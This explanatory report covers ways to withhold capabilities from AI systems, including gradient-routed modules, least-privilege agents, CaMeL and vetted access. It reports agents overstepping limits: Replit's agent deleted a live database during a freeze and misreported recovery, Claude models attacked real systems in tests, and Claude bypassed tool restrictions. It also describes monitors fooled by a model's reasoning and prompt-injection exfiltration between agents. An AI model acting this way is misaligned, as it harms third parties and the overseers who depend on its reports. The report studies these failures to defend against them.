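If the trouble with unlearning is that everything is mixed together, a developer could keep the unwanted ability separate from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this by controlling gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's parameters after each batch of text. To confine biology to one part of a model, they proceed as follows:

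1. They reserve a small share of the parameters in every layer for biology.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, they apply the corrections only to the reserved parameters.
3. When it trains on text clearly labelled as something else, they switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, they train the whole model in the normal way.
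5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

One test of selective gradient masking used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, or 92 million tokens. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment took just as long. When the knowledge was removed with RMU, an unlearning method, 50 steps, or 13 million tokens, were enough to restore it. The main drawback of selective gradient masking is that it slowed training on other subjects by about 5% to 6%.

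Unlike filtering, this method tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise in biology, unlabelled text about biology mostly changes those parameters too. The researchers measured this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model train on all 144 million tokens. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had seen about 1 million tokens of it in ordinary training.

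### How GRAM works

A single deletable part gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the ability and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

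Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block that transforms a list of numbers and passes it on. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module for each subject. The output of the layer is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*ᵢₙ)

Here *h*ᵢₙ is the list of numbers that enters the layer, *E*₁ is the core, and *E*₂ to *E*_N are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. With four modules, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) runs the core and the virology module, and the other three add nothing to the result.

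During training, virology text passes through both the core and the virology module. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches also update the core, about half in the main experiment. Updating the core more often makes the model better at virology, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so the core learns to work with or without one.

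To judge the result, Roland and colleagues use a measure called the compute ratio. It compares the model with an ordinary one of the same size that trained on everything:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ steps in its full training

If a GRAM model with its cybersecurity module off predicts cybersecurity text as well as the ordinary model did after 30,000 of its 100,000 training steps, its compute ratio for cybersecurity is 0.3. A perfect system would score at least 1 on every subject it should keep and 0 on every subject it should lack. But general knowledge of language always helps a little with a missing subject. In a small test on children's stories, the score for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, so neither method came close to 0.

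GRAM's main benefit is that it needs fewer training runs than filtering. Its four modules give five simple capability profiles: the core alone, or the core with one of the four subjects. Filtering would require training five models to get the same profiles, while GRAM requires one training run. The modules can also be combined, which allows 16 profiles in total. Adapters, which are small add-ons trained after the main model, did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time, but performance fell when several ran together.

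The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM came close to filtering on the removed subjects, and the gap between both methods and an ordinary model widened with scale. When half of the training text had no label, GRAM did better than filtering, with an average compute ratio on removed subjects of 0.60 against 0.85.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did and clearly better than unlearning, but the attack used only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say a stronger attacker should expect at least partial success. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which worked on the project, calls the results preliminary. GRAM has not been used in any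 of its products, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be".

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments with related methods on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. These methods confine unwanted behaviour to adapters on a finished model, so they cannot remove what the model learned earlier.

### Users of a hosted model and holders of the weights

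Most of the recoveries above require the attacker to change the weights. People who use a model on the provider's servers can't do that freely, so they mostly have to rely on prompts. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, but they can inspect the training data, turn down a job or withdraw the service.

| What the developer did | What a hosted user can try | What a holder of the weights can do |
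|---|---|---|
| Trained the model to refuse | Reword the request | Strip the refusals with a little fine-tuning |
| Unlearned the subject | Ask in another format | Restore much of it with a few examples |
| Filtered the training data | Put the missing information in the prompt | Fine-tune on the missing material |
| Switched a module off | Put the missing information in the prompt | Switch it on again |
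| Deleted the module | Put the missing information in the prompt | Fine-tune on the missing material |

The difference is greatest for a module that is switched off. On a hosted model, no prompt can turn it back on if the provider has built the system properly. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) tested such a system by adding new modules to two existing open-weight models. The modules ran only if a trusted record of the user's permissions allowed it, regardless of the user's messages. The tests included false claims to be an administrator and damaged permission records. None of the new modules ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access.

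That result shows that the lock works but, as Huang and Singh stress, not that the rest of the model lacks the ability. They added their modules to models that had already learned from unfiltered text. GRAM separates the subjects during the original training, so locking a module should remove more of the ability.

The provider can switch a module back on for anyone it chooses, such as a laboratory with vetted access. Anyone who downloads the weights with the module included can switch it on too, so the developer has to delete the module before an open release. Recovering the capability is then roughly as hard for an attacker as it is with a filtered model.

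*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists resistance to that kind of fine-tuning among the problems that are still unsolved. A developer also gets only one attempt at it, because nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model. If users find a way around a safeguard on a hosted model, the provider can replace the model for everyone. Recovering a removed capability will probably also get cheaper than this year's $80 as the price of computing falls.

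## Does withholding a tool from an AI agent work better than an instruction?

Few operators can restrain an AI agent by removing abilities from its weights, since the agent needs general skills to be useful. Operators can instead tell the agent not to use a tool in a certain way, or they can withhold the tool. The agent faces no penalty for disobeying an instruction, and it may work for hours with nobody watching.

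### Least privilege for agents

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the access its job requires. An agent's access consists of tools, files, credentials (such as passwords) and network routes. The table applies the principle to an invented agent that writes interview summaries.

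| Kind of access | Removal | Check by other software | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No email tool | Email goes out only after a person approves it | "Do not send email" |
| Files | The agent's folder holds only today's transcripts | The file server rejects requests for other folders | "Open only today's transcripts" |
| Credentials | No password for the applicant database | A password that permits reading but no changes | "Do not change the database" |
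| Network routes | No internet connection | A firewall that permits one address | "Do not visit other websites" |

An operator has to consider an agent's tools, internet access and passwords together, because a general tool can replace a specific one that was withheld. For example, an agent with a command line can write and run its own programs, so if it also has an internet connection and a mail password, it can send email without an email tool.

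Stix and colleagues advise operators to ask whether the task needs a given affordance (something the environment lets the agent do), and then to consider every action it would make possible. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) propose starting from the mistakes a model makes in tests. In their example, an analyst with a "secret" clearance asks an assistant to summarise notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. The assistant should leave those lines out of the summary and propose markings for a human to confirm. Including the unmarked lines, or adding markings without telling anyone, would be mistakes.

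Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions the assistant might have and remove two of them, permission to edit the notes and permission to summarise unmarked lines. This blocks every wrong answer in the test and leaves the right one possible. But it assumes that something enforces the limits. If a separate program passes only the marked lines to the model, the model cannot include the others in its summary. If the model has to skip the unmarked lines itself, removing the permission only amounts to instructing it not to summarise them.

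### The Replit incident

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had a working connection to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating the production database from a development database for the agent to work on. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code but not change it.

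When test and live data are kept in separate databases, a mistaken command destroys only the test copy. The agent can still write a faulty update that the user then publishes, so the separation protects live data better against sudden deletion than against bad design.

### Design-based and behaviour-based safety claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to as well. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished arguments that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, and that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues sort claims into assertion-based,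 constraint-based and capability-based, and expect real safety cases to mix them.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not attack outside systems during a test.

| Basis | Claim | What could make it false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the skill to break into a real system | Further training or better tools | Measure the model's skill |
| Behaviour | The model will refuse, or stop when it sees that a target is real | A situation unlike those in earlier tests | Observe the model in many situations |
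| Design | The test machine has no route to the internet | A configuration mistake or an unknown flaw | Try to connect |

Claims about what a model can't do or how it will behave are hard to establish because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover a model's capabilities after training, and its behaviour varies with the prompt. Design-based claims have a great advantage if someone tests them, because a program can check for an open internet connection in seconds.

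### The 2026 test-environment incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to find secret information in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the internet connection open without either company knowing.

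Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

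| Model | What happened | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It entered third parties' systems | It treated nearly everything as part of the exercise, though it tried to abandon the task eight times |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
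| Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed | It reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | It entered an unrelated company's system | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These incidents don't show whether removing a tool works better than an instruction, because the models still had internet access and none of the prompts limited where they could search. The phrase "no internet access" falsely described the environment. It may have made matters worse, since a model that believes it has no connection has a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise.

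Anthropic thinks that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In its August guidance, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic therefore tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An operator who both gives this instruction and blocks internet access has some protection if either fails.

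### How Anthropic's own assessment changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends). By September, it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now faulted the models themselves for what it called biased reasoning, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessly pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

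Much of the evidence came from restarting the models partway through the recorded runs, sometimes with edited information. Clearer signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, because it continued in most of the reruns.

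Anthropic also built a simulated version of the tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they described the environment as fake in their reasoning. They were right, so the figures may overstate how often they would do this on a real network.

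Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because one partner had built all four tests. That explains why the connection was open, but not why one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on.

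Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

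### Checking that a route is closed

An operator who relies on a missing affordance has to verify that it is missing. Anthropic admitted that it had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

1. Block every outside connection except the one to the model, unless the test needs internet access.
2. Verify this configuration before each evaluation.
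3. Have the model look for ways out under close human supervision, and tell it to stop and report any it finds.
4. Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
5. Monitor the run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

The third step matters because a barrier can exist and still fail. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw that a simple connection test would have missed. Agents also have a lot of time to look for such flaws. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a workaround too tedious for a person may not deter an agent.

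Agents also get around milder restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

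Monitoring an agent is less effective than closing its outside connection. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. A separate safeguard that checks actions before they run would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. A network with no outside connection prevents both models from reaching outside systems, however plausible their reasoning.

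### CaMeL and untrusted text

Operators can't withhold a tool that the task requires. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers, and a message may contain an instruction such as "forward this inbox to me". This attack is called indirect prompt injection. A developer can tell the model to ignore such text, but the model then has to work out which sentences are instructions.

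Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different defence, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It lets the agent keep its tools but limits what untrusted text can make it do with them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes to go to Dana:

1. A planning model reads the request and the list of tools but never sees the notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them, look up Dana's address and send the email.
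2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads them. But hostile text can still change the data that a planned step uses, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. If the notes contain a false address for Dana, a policy can check the data's labels and block the email because the recipient is not among the permitted readers. The summary may still be misleading, since the second model does read the hostile text.

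Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. With CaMeL, the agent solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used roughly three times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance comparable and says that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL is much more secure than either repeating the user's request after the untrusted text or giving the agent only the tools it seems to need. Limiting the tools fails when the attack uses the same tool as the task, because an agent that can send the user's email can also send one for the attacker.

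CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants' details to a coworker on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the data to that address.

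The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The average security gain over ordinary CaMeL is tiny, but an attacker who knows about the gap in ordinary CaMeL can target it. The researchers ran these tests without any security policies, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that change only the data.

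### An email assistant that can draft but not send

A hypothetical email assistant reads a manager's inbox and saves replies in a drafts folder. It has no tool for sending them, so the manager has to press "send".

| What the assistant can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Send a reply to the wrong person | Put the wrong address in a draft |
| Forward the inbox to a stranger who asks for it | Copy confidential details from one conversation into a draft for another |
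| Commit the company to a price | Propose a price that the manager approves without reading |
| Send 500 messages in a minute | Write 500 drafts, so that the manager misses a bad one |

It can also leave an important message out of its morning summary, which requires no sending at all.

The vendor still has to check that the assistant has no other way to send text. If it has a calendar tool, it may be able to put a message in an invitation, which the calendar emails to the guests. Credentials can also be too broad. As of 2025, the permission that let a program create drafts in Gmail also let it send them, so a vendor that wanted to allow only drafts had to put its own software between the model and Gmail.

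### Why users grant the missing permission

If the manager gets 60 drafts a day and spends 20 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 20 minutes a day, or about 73 hours over 220 working days. If one draft in 200 contains a serious mistake, there will be 66 such drafts a year.

| How the manager works | Hours a year | Serious mistakes sent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and catches 80% | 73 | 13 |
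| Skims out of habit and catches 30% | Up to 73 | 46 |
| Lets the assistant send everything | 0 | 66 |

A careful manager prevents 53 mistakes a year, but one who has started to skim prevents only 20. Automatic sending then seems to save a lot of time for little extra risk. If the product has a switch for it, the manager can restore that ability with one click.

Users of coding agents do something similar. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding tool, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had evidently replaced step-by-step approval with general supervision. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give agents broader permissions, and an employer that pays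 for those 73 hours has an obvious reason to grant them.

A vendor can reduce the temptation by offering a narrower permission. If 40 of the 60 daily drafts go to colleagues, the assistant could send those automatically and leave the other 20 for review, which would cut the manager's reviewing time to about 24 hours a year. Mistakes in internal email would go out unchecked, but the assistant still could not write to a customer or a stranger on its own. The software that sends the mail has to check the recipients, because if the model decides who counts as a colleague, the limit is only an instruction again. An employer that wants the limit to last must also prevent the manager's account from changing it.

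## What do honest users lose, and who can bring the capability back?

The manager whose email assistant now only drafts messages wants it to send them automatically again, because reviewing drafts takes time. Most removals make the product less useful to honest users, and their complaints give the vendor a reason to restore the capability. The vendor can also do this more easily than anyone else, because it usually still has the code, the data or the model.

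### The misuse–use tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the misuse–use tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces a response. To prevent sexual deepfakes, a developer can stop its model from making them, a social network can find and delete them, and a court can punish the people who make them.

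Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions tend to become less targeted the closer they are to the core capability. A model that can't write about violence can't write threats, but it also can't discuss a war novel. The developer has to decide what the model can write before anyone has asked for it, while a court can consider what someone did with the text.

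This is only a tendency. When OpenAI stopped one API setting from affecting the probabilities the API returned, model theft became more difficult and hardly any honest developers lost anything. Anderljung and Hazell also use "capabilities interventions" to include filters and identity checks as well as removals. Filters can block harmless requests too. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

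"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that restrictions on capabilities are most justified when the harm is large, when later measures work poorly, or when the restriction barely affects honest use. The app DeepNude, which removed the clothes from people in photographs, had almost no honest use. Drug-discovery models are harder to judge. Two researchers reversed the safety setting of one such model, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, but such models may also help find medicines.

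To compare measures, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. In a simplified form, which assumes that a measure completely blocks everyone it affects, the calculation is

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per use) × (share of misuses stopped ÷ share of uses blocked)

The first two terms form the value ratio, and the last is the targetedness ratio. (The paper's prose defines targetedness as the inverse of this ratio, but its formula and examples use the version here.) A measure does more good than harm when the product exceeds 1.

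### An example with a million users

Suppose an AI product has a million users and 1,000 of them want to misuse it. If the vendor removes a function, 800 misusers give up, and 5% of the other 999,000 users lose something they need. If the vendor keeps the function and adds a classifier, the classifier stops 950 misusers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other users. The last column of the table assumes that each successful misuser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

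| Measure | Misusers who succeed | Honest users who lose out | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 63% |
| Removal | 200 | 49,950 | 18% |
| Classifier | 50 | 4,995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 10 | 54,695 | 1.0% |

If the vendor has to choose one measure, the classifier is better on every count. Its targetedness ratio is 95 ÷ 0.5 = 190, compared with 80 ÷ 5 = 16 for the removal. The classifier is worth having if a misuse does at least 5.3 times as much harm as blocking an honest user. The removal is worth having only if a misuse does at least 62 times as much.

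The classifier can lose this advantage overnight if someone publishes a wording that gets past it. If it then stopped only 300 misusers, removing the capability would stop 500 more, but 44,955 more honest users would lose the function. Removal would be the better choice if one misuse did more than 90 times as much harm as one honest user losing the function. A fake nude of a classmate probably does that much harm, while a spam email probably doesn't.

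When a few successful misuses could be catastrophic, the vendor may need both a classifier and the removal. Adding the removal to a working classifier stops only 40 more misusers and takes the function away from another 49,700 honest users. That is a poor trade for ordinary harms, but the removal also cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 3.9 percentage points. If each of those honest users loses $100, the total loss is about $5 million, and the removal is worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more than $128 million of damage.

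The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes the two measures fail independently. Someone skilled enough to rebuild a function is probably also good at fooling a classifier. That person may also be more dangerous than the average misuser, so counting the misusers a measure stops can overstate the harm it prevents.

The 5% figure also doesn't show which users are affected. Microsoft's exception for blind users of Azure Face shows that removing a capability can hurt people who have few alternatives. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of academics. If they lost access to advanced models, it would also be harder for society to understand those models.

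### Why legal theorists object to restraint by design

Some legal scholars see a further loss, even when a design blocks only misuse. In *Code, Control, and Choice* (2005), Roger Brownsword worried that if a society made wrongdoing impossible, its members would no longer choose to do right. For example, if a recruiter doesn't sort candidates by health because the software can't do it, that doesn't show respect for the candidates.

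Karen Yeung raises a more practical objection in *Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design* (2008). Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so they rely on police, prosecutors and judges to apply a rule sensibly. A design that forces an outcome leaves no room for that discretion. People who never see an option also may not realise that someone took it away.

Mireille Hildebrandt has used the example of a car that detects a tired driver and either warns the driver or stops. A driver taking an injured child to hospital could ignore the warning and justify that to a court later, but would have no way to disobey a car that had stopped. Hildebrandt does see a role for design, and in *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) she argues for "legal protection by design", which would build legal safeguards into technology while keeping people able to contest its effects.

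Similarly, suppose an employee suspects that her firm rejects applicants from one ethnic minority. With the rival product, she can break the firm's rule by sorting past decisions by the ethnicity field, take the result to a lawyer and defend herself as a whistleblower. The interview assistant has no ethnicity field, so she can't do this and has much less evidence.

These objections, like Lessig's worry about who decides, are weaker when customers can choose another product. They are much stronger when a law requires every vendor to leave the function out, or when one or two companies control the platform, as Apple and Google did with contact tracing. Automatic enforcement has the same problem, since a classifier also refuses requests without taking the user's reasons into account.

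### Overrides and vetted access

A vendor can answer part of the criticism by publishing what it left out and why, and by giving users somewhere to complain. This takes little effort and would address Yeung's worry about hidden decisions, but it doesn't help someone who needs the function today.

Many hospitals solve that problem with "break-glass" access to medical records. In an emergency, a doctor can open a restricted record after giving a reason. The system logs the access and someone reviews it later. This works fairly well because the hospital knows who the doctor is and the doctor has a job to lose. An AI vendor with millions of customers has much less control over them.

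To offer an override, the vendor also has to keep the capability in the product and enforce a rule restricting its use, instead of removing it.

Vetted access means checking people before they can use a capability. For drug-discovery models, Anderljung and Hazell suggest an API that withholds highly toxic molecules from most users but lets researchers who work on countermeasures apply for access. The API's owner would also log who requested what.

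OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for computer security, where a request to find a flaw can look the same from a defender and an attacker. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with these routes to admission:

- Individuals verify their identity.
- Companies request access for a whole team.
- Researchers who need more capable or permissive models apply to an invitation-only programme.

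Members still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data, spreading malware and testing systems without permission. The scheme mostly relaxes automatic enforcement for people OpenAI chooses to trust. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them may find it harder to enter the more permissive tiers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, regulators make a similar decision. Researchers who want internal data from the largest platforms apply to a national authority. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also explain why they need the data to study risks to society, and publish their results free of charge. The scheme covers data, not AI capabilities, but a regulator could use the same rules to decide who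 gets a restricted model.

Vetting could change the result in the example. If the vendor restores the function to 60% of the honest users who lost it, and 20 misusers also get in with false credentials, the removal stops 780 misusers and leaves 19,980 honest users without the function. The harm per misuser needed to justify the removal falls from 62 times an honest user's loss to about 26 times, before counting the cost of the checks.

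### Ring's police requests

A vendor can also bring a removed feature back for everyone. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, let police ask for video through a tool in its Neighbors app called Request for Assistance, which it closed in January 2024. Police could still get a warrant or ask residents in person, and customers still had cameras that stored video on Ring's servers.

Twenty months later, in September 2025, Ring launched a successor called Community Requests. Police now send requests through Axon, which makes body cameras and manages police evidence. Customers decide whether to share anything. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* reports that Ring posts every request publicly.

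In October 2025 Ring announced it would also connect Community Requests to Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police. It cancelled the plan on February 12, 2026. Ring (2026) said the work would have taken much more time and money than expected, and that no customer's video had reached Flock. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that the cancellation followed an outcry over Ring's Super Bowl advert about a lost dog. The outcry may also have made Ring more willing to drop a difficult project.

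Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026) points out that Ring's arrangement with Axon continued. Ring defends it with the example of a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, when seven residents responded to a police request with 168 videos. By Ring's account, one video led police to a new witness, who helped them identify the suspect's vehicle. Closing the old tool had therefore removed something useful to investigators as well as a means of surveillance.

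Ring had left the cameras and the stored video in place, so it needed only a new request system and a partner to restore what it had withdrawn. A more durable option is end-to-end encryption, which customers can already turn on. It prevents Ring itself from viewing their video, but it is off by default and disables some features.

### Meta's face recognition

In November 2021, Meta announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photographs. It deleted more than a billion faceprints, the sets of numbers that describe individual faces, but kept the underlying software and did not rule out using face recognition in later products.

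Deleting the faceprints protected people against a leak or a court order for as long as Meta did not recreate them. It did little to stop Meta from doing so, because Facebook still had the photographs. If Meta used ten photographs of each of a billion people, and each photograph took a hundredth of a second of chip time, the work would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or $56,000 at $2 an hour.

Legal penalties were a much larger obstacle. Meta had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. In the rebuild-cost test, *C* was very small for Meta and *L* was very large.

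In October 2024, Meta began testing face recognition again for narrower purposes. It used the technology to catch scam adverts that misused celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts with a video selfie. Both uses protect people, and the selfie check compares a face with only one account. But they show that Meta had shut down a particular feature rather than given up the technology.

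Meta was also developing a use much closer to the old one. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* described February 2026 press reports about a feature called Name Tag, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them. According to an internal document, Meta planned to offer it first at a conference for the blind. The document also said that privacy campaigners would be busy with other matters.

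In June 2026 Wired found parts of the system in the app that accompanies Meta's glasses. Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* reports that the software could turn faces into biometric signatures, compare them with a database on the wearer's phone and alert the wearer to a match. Core components were on phones as early as January, though Meta had not activated them. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times.

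The next version, released a day after Wired's article, no longer contained them. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that Meta called the feature purely exploratory. *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), an EFF article, credits the public outcry for the removal. The timing makes that plausible, but since Meta could delete the code within a day, it could probably restore it in its next update.

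Meta was still interested in the idea that summer. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent published in August for a system that would recognise the people at an event and make a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, and no launch had been reported by then.

### Which laws require a missing capability?

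Public pressure worked on Ring and Meta for a while, but neither company had to keep its promise. The table compares some laws, standards and technical systems that could bind a vendor more firmly.

| What binds the vendor | What it demands | Missing capability or rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on social scoring | No scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | A rule about consequences |
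| EU ban on emotion inference at work and school | No sale or use for that purpose, except for medical or safety reasons | A missing function in products made for these places, and a rule for general tools |
| GDPR, Article 25 | By default, only the personal data each purpose needs | Sometimes missing data, otherwise safeguards |
| EU ban on nudification tools | No purpose-built tools without consent, and adequate safeguards in other systems | A missing product in the first case, and the vendor's choice in the second |
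| UK offence of supplying intimate-image generators | No supply for that use, with a defence for those who took all reasonable steps | Mostly a rule, which removal can help satisfy |
| England's standards for AI in schools | Filtering, monitoring and support for pupils' development | Mostly added functions |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Servers that run only publicly logged software | A missing capability that outsiders can check |

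The AI Act's ban on social scoring doesn't require vendors to remove every scoring feature. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the ban applies when a score based on someone's behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A bank may still score a borrower's repayments, but the same software could break the law if a landlord used its scores to reject people for what they post online.

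The ban on inferring emotions at work comes closer to requiring vendors to remove a capability. A vendor can't sell a camera system that shows managers which staff look angry. But the sales ban covers only systems offered for use in workplaces or education, so a vendor can keep the function in a product for market research. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it wouldn't cover an interview product that rated a candidate's nervousness from a typed transcript.

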